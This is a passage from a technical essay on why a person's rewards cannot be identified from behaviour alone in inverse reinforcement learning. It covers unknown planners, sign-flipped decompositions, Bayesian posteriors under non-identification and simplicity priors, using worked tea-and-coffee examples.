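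Econometricians often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one *anchor action* in each state, usually at zero. Under the theorem that Kang presents, the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor then determine all the other rewards. Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The office example supports both views. An observer who sets the rewards for staying at the desk and returning without tea to zero infers the tea reward. One who sets the rewards for staying at the desk and returning *with* tea to zero infers the walk reward. Either choice fits any behavior that the planner can produce while the corridor is open, so it restricts nothing there. If somebody blocks the corridor, the two rewards predict different behavior, and at most one prediction can be right.

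### What more environments repair

Armstrong and Mindermann summarize a 2016 distinction by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh between two kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. *Representational* unidentifiability means that different numbers express the same preferences, as when an observer adds a constant to all rewards or multiplies them by a positive number. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it doesn't matter for a single person. Adding up the rewards of several people does require a common scale. *Experimental* unidentifiability means that different preferences lead to the same behavior in the environments the observer has seen. The observer can remove it by watching optimal behavior in a class of environments that covers all possible transition probabilities.

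The blocked corridor is an experiment of this kind. Both actions now leave the person at the desk, so their choice depends only on the immediate rewards. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they will set out 27% of the time under the tea reward and 85% of the time under the walk reward. A few dozen choices should be enough to distinguish the two rewards. This one extra environment removes all the potential shaping in the table except for an added constant, because it reveals the gap between the rewards for walking and staying, and only a potential that is the same in both states leaves that gap unchanged.

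Rawat and Rust report a general proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. Repainting the corridor, for example, would not help the observer, because the same actions would still lead to the same places. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that watching experts with different planning horizons can identify both the reward and the discount factor when neither is known.

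If the planner is known, an observer who can vary the environment can identify the reward almost completely, apart from its units. But every step of the argument relies on the planner to predict what a person with a given reward would do in the new environment.

### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. The theorem also states that any planner that produces π for at least one reward function is part of some decomposition of π into a planner and a reward function. Behavior therefore rules out no reward function, and the only planners it rules out are those that could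 never have produced it.

In the drinks machine example, the theorem allows a decomposition in which the person cares only about staying dry and would choose tea 80% of the time whatever they cared about. This decomposition is *degenerate*, meaning that someone can build it mechanically from the policy and learn nothing useful about values from it. Nobody believes it, but it fits the person's choices, so the grounds for rejecting it must come from something other than those choices. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

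It is tempting to dismiss the theorem because its planner ignores the reward. A second construction by Armstrong and Mindermann avoids this objection. For any planner p, they define the negative planner −p as the one that does for each reward function what p would do for its opposite:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If (p, R) is a decomposition of π, so is (−p, −R), because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. This *sign flip* reverses the reward, so whatever was best for the person is now worst. The planner −p is as sensitive as p to what the person wants, but responds in the wrong direction. The reliable tea lover and the contrary coffee lover are such a pair, up to a constant.

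Blocking the corridor separated the two rewards when the planner was known, but it can't separate a decomposition from its sign flip. A person with the tea reward who plans well stays at the desk when the corridor is blocked. The sign-flipped person dislikes tea, enjoys the walk and always does what serves them worst, so they stay at the desk too. More generally, if the planner p takes both a reward function R and an environment e, then (−p)(−R, e) = p(R, e) for every e. The two hypotheses therefore predict the same behavior in every environment, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many environments we observe the person in.

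The same holds for rewards other than R and −R if the observer places no limits on the planner, because every reward function can then be paired with a planner that produces the person's behavior in each environment.

### How restricting the planners helps

In practice an observer considers only some class of planners. The rewards that fit a policy π are those R for which some planner p in the class satisfies p(R) = π. Adding planners to the class can enlarge this set of rewards but never shrink it. A class that allows for more human biases is more realistic, but it may also leave more of the person's values undetermined.

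How much the set grows depends on which planners the observer adds. Suppose they know that the person is Boltzmann-rational but don't know β, except that it is positive. For a single choice such as tea or coffee, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in reward. A β of ln 4 with a difference of 1 gives the same behavior as a β of 2 ln 4 with a difference of 0.5. The observer loses only the scale. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general: a learner who assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, as does one who uses the wrong weight on the bonus of a maximum-entropy agent. (Other mistakes about the planner are more serious.)

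If β can also be negative, then a β of −ln 4 with a difference of −1 also gives 80% tea, so the sign flip returns. In this example, only the assumption that β > 0 distinguishes a preference for tea from a preference for coffee, though most researchers who write it down probably regard it as part of the definition. A useful test for any class of planners is whether it contains both p and −p for some p that fits the data.

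Classes of planners with more psychological detail can work too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Such biases can leave distinctive patterns in behavior. If someone plans to skip dessert and then orders it when the trolley arrives, a bias toward the present explains this more easily than a stable taste for dessert. The method works because the class contains a few specific biases. If it also contained the negative of each planner, every explanation would again have a mirror image that fits equally well.

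### The same act, different beliefs

Even if the observer assumes that the person is perfectly rational, different rewards can fit the same behavior, because the person acts on beliefs the observer may not know. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a reward of −1. One person thinks the chance of rain is 50% and would get a reward of −4 from getting wet. Another thinks the chance is 10% and would get −20. Both expect −2 without the umbrella, so both take it. Even if they made Boltzmann-rational mistakes, they would leave it at home equally often, because only the product of the probability of rain and the reward for getting wet affects the choice.

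Rawat and Rust point out that, for decisions over time, the policy depends jointly on the reward function, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about where each action leads, so an observer cannot recover all three from the policy without further restrictions. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from the data and infer the rewards. At a drinks machine with swapped labels, this assumption would lead the observer to infer exactly the wrong preference.

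We can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Anderson and colleagues (2025) used that goal, along with some assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, to infer from the direction of the serves how the players thought each direction affected their chances.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains how experiments can do this more generally. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor decides which one works. The experimenters set the probability α that the factor is present, tell the agent, and record the value of α at which it switches treatments. At that value, the agent must consider the two equally good, which gives an equation for its beliefs. Suppose treatment A can work only if the factor is present and treatment B only if it is absent, and the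 agent switches from B to A when α passes 40%. If it cares only about cures, it must think that B, under the right conditions, is two-thirds as effective as A, because 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt extends this method to almost all causal models of a certain type. If an agent responds optimally to every intervention in a large family, and an observer knows its goal, the observer can infer its causal model of everything relevant to that goal from its choices. The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't itself change the environment, but it allows for slightly suboptimal choices.

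Without interventions, even knowing an AI system's goal isn't enough to predict what it would do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a system that recommends treatments and has correct beliefs about the effect of each one on its current patients. 40% of them do well with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1. The system must then choose a treatment for new patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models can agree on all the existing data but differ about these patients. In one, 20% of them would do well with treatment 0 and 80% with treatment 1. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who can't tell which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it would choose.

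In this example, the data still narrow the range for the system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision, which is easier to meet if the new situation was common in the old data. Suppose 90% of the existing patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and of these, 80% did well with treatment 1 and 30% with treatment 0. Then treatment 1 has an advantage of at least 0.35 in every model that fits the data, so the system won't choose treatment 0.

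All of these methods for inferring beliefs take the goal as given. If the goal is also unknown, the agent that switches treatments at 40% may think A and B are equally effective but value a cure by B only two-thirds as much, perhaps because B has worse side effects. Levine concludes that no one can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behavior without further assumptions.

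Telling people the probabilities does not identify their values unless the observer also knows whether they believe what they were told. If both umbrella owners believe a forecast of 20%, the one who would lose 4 expects to lose only 0.8 and leaves the umbrella at home, while the one who would lose 20 still takes it. But an observer who sees a person take the umbrella after the forecast can't tell whether that person hates getting wet, or minds it only a little and has stopped listening to forecasts.

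## Work out where the posterior ends up with unlimited data

Two explanations that fit the same behavior keep their prior odds forever. This lets us calculate the whole posterior of an observer with unlimited data. We need only the observer's prior and the person's policy, and the calculation separates the behavior's contribution from the prior's.

### Splitting the parameter

Let φ stand for everything the data can settle and λ for the rest. For a person's behavior, φ is the policy, and λ says which decomposition of the policy is the true one. The likelihood then depends only on φ:

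p(data | φ, λ) = p(data | φ)

Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, calls such a split a *transparent parameterization*. By Bayes' rule, the joint posterior is

p(φ, λ | data) = p(data | φ) p(φ) p(λ | φ) / p(data)

Summing over λ removes the factor p(λ | φ), because it adds up to 1 (for a continuous λ, the sum is an integral):

p(φ | data) = p(data | φ) p(φ) / p(data)

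Dividing the first line by the second gives the central result:

p(λ | φ, data) = p(λ | φ)

For a given φ, the belief about λ is the same after the data as before, whatever the data are and however many there are. The data can affect the belief about λ only by changing the belief about φ:

p(λ | data) = Σ p(λ | φ) p(φ | data)

Since φ is identifiable, its posterior normally concentrates on the true value φ₀ as data accumulate, so the sum over φ approaches p(λ | φ₀). In the limit, the observer spreads belief over the identified set in the proportions given by the prior conditional on φ₀.

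Unlimited data rules out every planner–reward pair that doesn't yield the observed policy. The prior probabilities of the remaining pairs are then rescaled to add up to 1. The posterior probability of a reward function is the sum of the rescaled probabilities of the pairs that contain it.

### Where Ann and Bob end up

If the person picks tea 80% of the time, two of the four combinations remain, the reliable tea lover and the contrary coffee lover. Ann gave them prior probabilities of 0.475 and 0.025, so her probability that the person prefers tea ends at 0.475/(0.475 + 0.025) = 0.95. Bob gave them 0.18 and 0.28, so his ends at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39. After eight teas and two coffees, both are already within 0.0003 of these final values, so even a billion more cups at the same rate would barely change them.

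Ann's belief about the preference has moved from 0.5 to 0.95 and Bob's from 0.3 to 0.39, so data can affect beliefs about something unidentified. Before the first cup, Ann thought that tea lovers mostly drink tea, so learning the policy gave her evidence about the preference. But how much her belief changed depended on her prior, and more cups don't reduce that dependence.

We can also measure how strongly the cups support a tea preference for Ann and for Bob. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, point out that averaging the likelihood over the identified parameter, weighted by its prior given the unidentified one, can leave a likelihood that depends on the unidentified parameter. Ann assigns probability 0.95 to a tea lover picking tea at a rate of 80% and 0.05 to a rate of 20%. For a coffee lover, she reverses these probabilities. Once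 the cups have ruled out the 20% rate, her likelihood ratio in favor of a tea preference is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Bob's is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

If Ann and Bob had known that the person was reliable, each cup of tea would have multiplied their odds by 4. Because they don't know this, even an endless series of cups multiplies each one's odds only by their prior odds that the person is reliable. That is slightly more than the effect of two cups from a person known to be reliable for Ann, and less than the effect of one for Bob.

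A colleague who starts at 0.3, like Bob, but thinks the person is equally likely to be reliable or contrary learns nothing about the preference. This colleague's prior treats preference and policy as independent, so the two remaining combinations have prior probabilities of 0.15 and 0.35. The posterior is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35), which is 0.3 again.

### Is this a problem for Bayesians?

Dennis Lindley described the result in a 1971 review of Bayesian statistics, in a passage that Gustafson quotes in *Concluding Thoughts*. Lindley wrote that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach." He then stated the result for a parameter that doesn't appear in the likelihood, and added that the data usually still change its overall distribution, unless it is independent of the other parameters. The quoted sentence became famous, and San Martín (2018) complains in *Identifiability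 of structural characteristics* that most Bayesian statisticians have followed it ever since. San Martín considers the role of identification in Bayesian statistics still open to debate.

Joseph Kadane observed in 1974 that identification is a property of the likelihood function, which, as Florens and Simoni put it, is the same whether or not one takes a Bayesian view. A prior can make up for missing information, but it doesn't make the data more informative.

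Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, says that a Bayesian analysis is always possible with a proper prior, but that the data are completely uninformative about some quantities, so their prior and posterior distributions are identical. For Ann, the person's reliability is such a quantity. She starts at 0.95, and since she considers both preferences equally probable, she ends at 0.95 whether the person mostly drinks tea or mostly drinks coffee. Poirier also warns that with improper priors, which don't add up to 1, the posterior may be improper too.

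Lindley and Poirier agree on the mathematics. Ann can easily compute her 0.95, and it is correct given her prior. The problem arises if she reports it as something she learned from watching the machine, because Bob watched the same machine and got 0.39. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, which is about economic models, treats a badly chosen prior as a greater concern when the data can't fully determine a parameter.

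### When many values remain

The identified set is often a range. Suppose a survey records people's ages in completed years, and the recorded average is 40. The true average is then between 40 and 41, and recording more people in the same way won't narrow that range. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, uses rounded data like this as an example.

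Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, worked out what the posterior looks like in large samples. In their 2009 working paper, they approximate it with the prior for the parameter of interest conditional on the maximum likelihood estimate of φ. If this conditional prior doesn't change abruptly with φ, the approximation error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size.

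In the survey, an observer who considers every average between 40 and 41 equally probable, given the recorded average, would end up with a flat posterior over that range. Its central 90%, a *credible interval*, runs from 40.05 to 40.95 and so excludes values at both ends that the data don't rule out. Moon and Schorfheide show that Bayesian intervals can generally lie inside the identified set even with unlimited data, whereas conventional confidence sets extend slightly beyond it. The data do rule out averages outside 40 to 41. In a related class of models, *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves that the posterior falls to zero exponentially fast outside the identified set and stays above a positive constant inside it.

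An assumption about reliability can narrow the set. Suppose everyone in a large company takes one cup of tea or coffee, 60% take tea, and we want to know what share of the staff prefers tea. If tea lovers and coffee lovers each take their favorite drink at least 75% of the time, the share must be between 47% and 80%. It is 47% if tea lovers never make a mistake and coffee lovers take tea 25% of the time, and 80% if the reverse holds. Without any lower limit on reliability, every share from 0 to 100% is consistent with 60% taking tea.

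These figures follow from a formula in Gustafson's *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (2011) for a trait that a test sometimes misclassifies. Gustafson also asks how often a credible interval contains the truth when the data are unlimited. If the true parameters are drawn from the observer's prior, a 95% interval contains the truth in 95% of cases. For any one set of true parameters, however, the limiting interval either contains the truth or misses it, and more data of the same kind won't correct a miss.

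### The shape of the prior within the set

The posterior approaches the observer's prior for λ *given* φ₀, which generally differs from the overall prior for λ with the impossible values cut off. Both preferences remain possible for the tea drinker, so cutting off the impossible values would leave Ann at 0.5, but her correct final belief is 0.95.

Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, measured the effect of this difference in a simulated medical trial in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment. Even unlimited data from the trial only narrows the average treatment effect to a range. Conditioning on that range properly, instead of cutting off the prior at the ends of the range, raised the probability density at the true effect by about 15% on average. Using everything else in the data raised it by another 2.4%. But Gustafson drew the true parameters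 from the same prior that the analysis used, so these gains apply only to observers whose priors are roughly right.

The prior can also make the data appear to support an assumption that the data can't test. Gustafson's 2020 paper uses a survey in which 787 people gave blood for an HIV test. Of the results, 699 were negative, 52 were positive and 36 were missing. If none of the missing results were positive, 6.6% of the sample had HIV, and if all of them were, 11.2% did. An analyst who initially thinks every share of positives among the missing results is equally probable will still think so after any number of further tests, as long as nobody recovers the missing results.

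Analysts often assume instead that results are missing at random, which means here that people with and without HIV are equally likely to have a missing result. The data contain no information about whether this is true. Yet when Gustafson gave this assumption a prior probability of 0.5, its probability rose to 0.79 because of the number of missing results. The prior for the model without the assumption made it improbable that so few would be missing, while the prior for the model with it made every number about equally probable. If half the results had been missing, the same calculation would have lowered the assumption's probability.

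The same could happen to an observer who compares a simple model in which people are reliable with a broader one in which they may not be. If the simple model comes out ahead, the observer should check whether this is because it predicted the policy better. If so, the result would reflect the two models' priors over policies and would leave open whether this person is reliable.

### If the reliability can be anything

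Ann and Bob considered only two degrees of reliability, 0.8 and 0.2. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) lets reliability be any number between 0 and 1. A revised version of this working paper appeared as *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016). The theorem numbers differ between the two, and those below are from the 2006 version.

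In the paper's basic model, two observers watch the same endless sequence of signals and try to learn which of two states is true. For the tea drinker, the states are preferring tea and preferring coffee, and the signals are cups of one or the other. Each observer has a prior over the states and another over the probability that a signal points to the true state, which here is the drinker's reliability.

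- **Theorem 1:** If each observer is certain of a particular reliability above 1/2, both are sure that they will learn the preference and come to agree. They don't have to assume the same reliability.
- **Theorem 2:** The same holds if they are unsure of the reliability but certain that it is above 1/2.
- **Theorem 3:** If their priors for the reliability have a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, neither will ever become certain of the preference. If they also share the same prior for the reliability but start with different beliefs about the preference, they are sure to disagree forever.
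- **Theorem 4:** If they interpret the signals differently enough, there are starting beliefs from which their disagreement is sure to grow.

Theorem 3 does not require a density that is positive everywhere. Acemoglu and colleagues note that two possible values can be enough, as they are for Ann and Bob.

All four theorems are about what the observers expect before they see any signals. Theorems 2 to 4 rely on a formula for the final belief. Let q be an observer's prior probability that the person prefers tea, and r the long-run share of tea. Let f_T be the observer's prior density for the reliability of a tea lover, and f_C the density for a coffee lover. With unlimited data, the probability that the person prefers tea becomes

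1 / [1 + (1 − q)/q × R(r)], where R(r) = f_C(1 − r) / f_T(r)

The observer eventually learns r, which leaves only two explanations, a tea lover with reliability r or a coffee lover with reliability 1 − r. R(r) compares how plausible the observer found these two reliabilities before seeing any data. It plays the same role as p(λ | φ₀), with densities in place of probabilities.

Suppose two new colleagues, Dora and Emil, both use a Beta(4,2) prior for the reliability p, whether the person prefers tea or coffee. Its density is 20p³(1 − p), which peaks at 0.75, and the probability that p is below 1/2 is 19%. Dora starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person prefers tea, and Emil starts with 0.1.

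If 80% of the cups are tea, f_T(0.8) is 2.048 and f_C(0.2) is 0.128, so R is 1/16 and the cups multiply the odds on tea by 16. Dora's odds go from 1 to 16, a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. Emil's odds go from 1/9 to 16/9, a probability of 16/25, or 0.64. The table shows how their probabilities reach these values.

| Cups (80% tea) | Odds multiplied by | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
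| 10 | 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If Dora and Emil had known that the reliability was 0.8, the first ten cups would have multiplied their odds by 4,096. In the table, the last 900 of the thousand cups hardly matter, because they only make the estimate of r more precise, and Dora and Emil knew r well enough after the first 100.

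### How shared data can widen a disagreement

Dora and Emil end up closer together than they started, but Ann and Bob end up further apart. Ann and Bob's probabilities for a tea preference differed by 0.2 before the first cup and by 0.56 in the end, although they saw the same cups and made no mistakes.

Each of them was revising two beliefs at once. Bob thought the person probably preferred coffee, so when the cups were mostly tea, he took this partly as a sign that the person wasn't getting what they wanted. His probability that the person is reliable fell from 0.6 to 0.39, while Ann's stayed at 0.95. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same reaction among economists. An economist who believes subsidies have no effect on investment will be quicker to doubt the data or methods behind a nonzero estimate.

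Disagreement can arise even between people who start out agreeing about the preference. Suppose a third colleague, Faye, starts at 0.5 like Dora but considers every reliability between 0 and 1 equally probable. For Faye, R is always 1, so she stays at 0.5 while Dora moves to 0.94. If the person had picked tea exactly half the time, both would have stayed at 0.5. Theorem 4 excludes such cases by requiring the two observers' values of R to differ by more than some fixed amount, whatever the share of tea. Under that condition, the gap is certain to widen for a range of similar starting beliefs. Both observers can know this in advance, even though their predictions of the person's choices will converge.

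### Being almost certain about the reliability

Dora and Emil may disagree because they are too unsure how reliable people are. Observers who have watched many people at many machines may know this almost exactly. By Theorem 1, observers who are completely certain of the reliability agree. Whether nearly certain observers nearly agree depends on how quickly their priors for the reliability fall off away from the value they expect.

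Suppose one observer expects a reliability of about 0.8 and another expects about 0.7, and the person then picks tea 80% of the time. The first observer becomes almost certain that the person prefers tea, because this is how often they expected a tea lover to pick it. The second is surprised either way, because the person is either a tea lover whose reliability is 0.1 higher than expected or a coffee lover whose reliability is 0.5 lower.

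With a normal distribution around 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the smaller surprise is about 160,000 times as plausible as the larger one. This ratio grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks, so the second observer also becomes almost certain that the person prefers tea. That doesn't happen if the density falls off with the square of the distance, as it does far from the center of a Cauchy distribution. The larger surprise is five times as far from the center, so the smaller one is only about 25 times as plausible, however narrow the distribution gets. If the second observer starts with a probability of 0.1 that the person prefers tea, they end at about 0.74.

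Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds generally for priors of this form. Agreement returns in the limit if the tails are *rapidly varying*, as in normal and exponential distributions. It does not return if the observers expect different reliabilities and the tails are *regularly varying*, meaning they fall off roughly like a power of the distance. (A two-line summary in the 2016 article reverses the two cases, but the analysis before it is correct.) In both cases, each observer is almost certain of learning the preference. With regularly varying tails, each also expects the other to fall short of learning it.

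Heavy tails are a plausible assumption. The 2016 article points out that a normal distribution whose variance is uncertain leads to a t-distribution, which has heavy tails. An observer who has estimated people's reliability but isn't sure how accurate the estimate is would be in this position.

The 2016 article also proves, more generally, that for every model in which the observers are certain how to interpret the signals, there is a way to add an arbitrarily small doubt that leads to substantial lasting disagreement. This holds even if both observers expect exactly the same frequencies. Being almost sure how reliable people are therefore isn't enough to guarantee agreement. The proof only shows that such a doubt exists, though, and with thin tails a small doubt can do little harm.

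It is also unsafe to extrapolate from agreement so far. If observers would come to agree under the corresponding model with no doubt, observers with a small enough doubt will hold similar beliefs for a long time but may still drift apart later. At first, the data are too coarse to show that the frequency differs slightly from what one observer expected. Once the difference is clear, that observer has to decide what it means.

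### Surely people are right more often than they are wrong

Many readers will object that nobody seriously thinks the person at the machine is contrary. If people get what they want more often than not, someone who gets tea 80% of the time prefers tea.

This is correct in the two-drink model, by Theorem 2. If the density is zero for every reliability below 1/2, then f_C(0.2) is 0, so R is 0 and the final probability of a tea preference is 1 for any initial belief short of certainty, even if the observer doesn't know exactly how reliable people are.

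But we can't learn this assumption from the cups, because a contrary coffee lover would have produced the same ones. It has to be in the prior before the first cup. Florens and Simoni say that in parametric models, a prior can identify an unidentified parameter only by leaving no uncertainty about it, and they call such identification "completely artificial". That seems too harsh when the assumption is sensible, but the answer does come from the assumption rather than from the cups.

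Certainty is also a strong requirement. Suppose an observer assigns probability 0.999 to reliabilities above 1/2, spread evenly over that range, and 0.001 to those below, also spread evenly. Unlimited cups multiply this observer's odds on tea by 999. Someone who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.999, but a skeptic who starts at 999 to 1 against tea only reaches even odds, when under Theorem 2 they would have become certain of tea. So for observers with moderate priors, being nearly sure that people are right more often than wrong works almost as well as being certain.

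Acemoglu and colleagues argue that observers shouldn't rule out the other direction completely. They imagine a university president who has been told that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it make a good case for promoting a candidate, and five make a better one. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what she had been told about the journal. An observer who gives zero probability to being wrong about the signals can never react this way, however strange the data become.

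Theorem 2 also requires people to be usually right about the kind of choice the observer is watching. Suppose a person uses ten machines equally often and gets their favorite drink 80% of the time at nine of them. At the tenth, somebody has swapped the labels, so they get it only 20% of the time. Overall they are right 74% of the time, but an observer who watches only the tenth machine and applies the rule there will infer the wrong preference. It is much easier to believe that people are usually right across all their choices than that they are usually right about each kind of choice.

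## Find out what a simplicity prior favors

We can't learn from behavior that people usually choose what they want, so that assumption has to come from somewhere else, ideally from a general rule we already trust. The obvious candidate is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. "They like tea" sounds simpler than "they like coffee but keep getting the wrong drink", and a simplicity prior gives simpler explanations a higher probability.

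Without any prior, an assistant who wants to serve a person has no safe way to act. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem about *regret*, how far the assistant falls short of the best achievable total reward. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that behavior alone can't rule out. Similar theorems hold for many kinds of learning, and a simplicity prior usually avoids the problem.

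### How simplicity defeats the no-free-lunch theorems

*No-free-lunch theorems* show that no learning method beats guessing, on average, if every possible pattern is equally probable. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for all functions has therefore learned nothing about what 0 gives, although most people would say 0.

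One rival is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. It fits all three observations and gives 9 when x is 0. Past experience with other functions doesn't help by itself, because we would still have to guess what kind of function comes next, and the same theorem applies to that guess.

A simplicity prior breaks the tie in favor of "return x", which is a shorter program than its rival. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that every learner's accuracy on unseen items is exactly 50% when averaged over all ways of sorting items into two classes, but that a preference for low complexity is enough to learn from low-complexity data.

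Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to all programs in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* predicts by averaging the predictions of every program, weighted by a simplicity prior that it updates by Bayes' rule. No computer can carry it out exactly, but the average always gives the data at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that any program of length ℓ bits gives them. Suppose we score a predictor by its total surprise in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If some 500-bit program predicts traffic well, Solomonoff induction falls behind it by at most 500 bits, over any number of years. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version in which the programs can also use everything the observer already knows. Another predictor can then do much better only if its code contains further information about the data.

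A simplicity prior helps less in some other problems. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, study the search for the best option, such as the most effective mix of chemicals for a drug. If all functions from options to results are equally probable, a method that moves toward better results finds the best option no faster than one that moves toward worse results. Under a simplicity prior, some methods beat others, but no computable method does much better than random search.

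Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the guarantee of successful prediction comes from giving every hypothesis in the class some positive weight. The predictions would still converge to the truth with different positive weights, by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, and Sterkenburg finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds. Simplicity only sets the starting odds, which the data then correct. When the planner is known, each cup from the reliable tea drinker provides 1.2 bits of evidence on average, so the data would overcome even a 200-bit handicap after about 167 cups.

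Compatible planner–reward pairs all predict the same behavior, so the data never change the odds between them. A simplicity prior can help only if the sensible pairs are the ones with short descriptions.

### Three degenerate pairs

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong recalls that he first thought Kolmogorov complexity might help. He and Mindermann then found three pairs that are compatible with any policy π, give no useful information about values, and have short descriptions. In their setting, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and policies have no randomness. Suppose the person in the office always walks from the desk to the kitchen and returns with tea.

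The first pair combines the *indifferent planner* p_π, which produces π whatever reward function it receives, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. So p_π(0) = π.

The second uses the *greedy planner* p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 for the action that the policy π prescribes in each state and 0 for any other, so p_g(R_π) = π.

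The third flips the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the second. The planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R_π gives −1 for the prescribed action and 0 for the others, so (−p_g)(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

| State | Action | Does the person take it? | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | Stay | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desk | Walk to the kitchen | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
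| Kitchen | Return with tea | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Kitchen | Return without tea | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first account, the person wants nothing and acts out of pure habit. In the second, they want to do exactly what they do. In the third, they hate everything they do and pick the worst option every time.

An assistant who believed the first account would have no reason to do anything. One who believed the second would never correct the person, because on that account the person makes no mistakes. Even locking themselves out every Monday would earn the maximum reward under R_π. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behavior tend to be of this kind, where every decision we make is the best one we could have made. An assistant who believed the third account would try to stop the person from doing whatever they normally do.

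### Why these pairs are short

Such contrived pairs might seem to need long descriptions. But a short program can build each of them out of any other compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann use six basic operations:

- f₁ adds the zero reward to a planner.
- f₂ adds the greedy planner to a reward function.
- f₃ applies a planner to its reward function, which gives the policy.
- f₄ reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function.
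- f₅ turns a policy into its indifferent planner.
- f₆ turns a policy into the reward function for following it.

Each of these takes only a few lines in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that finds the largest number.

Applying f₃ to any compatible pair (p, R), including the sensible one if we knew it, gives the policy π. From π, f₅ and then f₁ give the indifferent pair, while f₆ and then f₂ give the greedy pair. Applying f₄ to the greedy pair gives its sign flip. Armstrong and Mindermann add f₄ on its own as a fourth recipe, which turns any pair into its sign flip. None of the recipes includes tea, offices or anything else about the person, so they don't get longer for someone with complicated behavior.

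A language is *c-reasonable* if none of the four recipes ever adds more than c bits to the shortest description of a pair. In symbols, with K for Kolmogorov complexity in that language and F for any of the recipes,

K(F(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if this holds for a c that seems intuitively low. They then prove two results.

**Proposition 7:** In a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

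Suppose the shortest compatible pair is m bits long. Applying the first three recipes to it gives the three degenerate pairs, so none of them is longer than m + c bits. They are also compatible, so none is shorter than m bits. These bounds hold whatever the shortest pair is. If m were a million and c were 50, each degenerate pair would be between 1,000,000 and 1,000,050 bits long.

**Proposition 8:** In a c-reasonable language, the lengths of a compatible pair and its sign flip differ by at most c bits.

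The fourth recipe flips the sign of a pair and makes it at most c bits longer. Applying the recipe twice restores the original pair, so the original is also at most c bits longer than its sign flip. This holds for every pair, including the sensible one.

The propositions are sound, but pairs "within c bits" of each other can have very different prior probabilities. A pair that is 50 bits longer than another starts out about 10¹⁵ times less probable. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted paper raised a similar concern, that the constant could be large and had no upper bound. The published version doesn't give a bound either. For the sign flip, the difference in length is probably small, since the two pairs differ only by two minus signs. For the other degenerate pairs, it depends on how many bits the recipes take.

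Proposition 7 also compares the degenerate pairs with the *shortest* pair, which may not be the sensible one. It shows that a simplicity prior won't rank the degenerate pairs very low, but not that it will rank them above the sensible pair.

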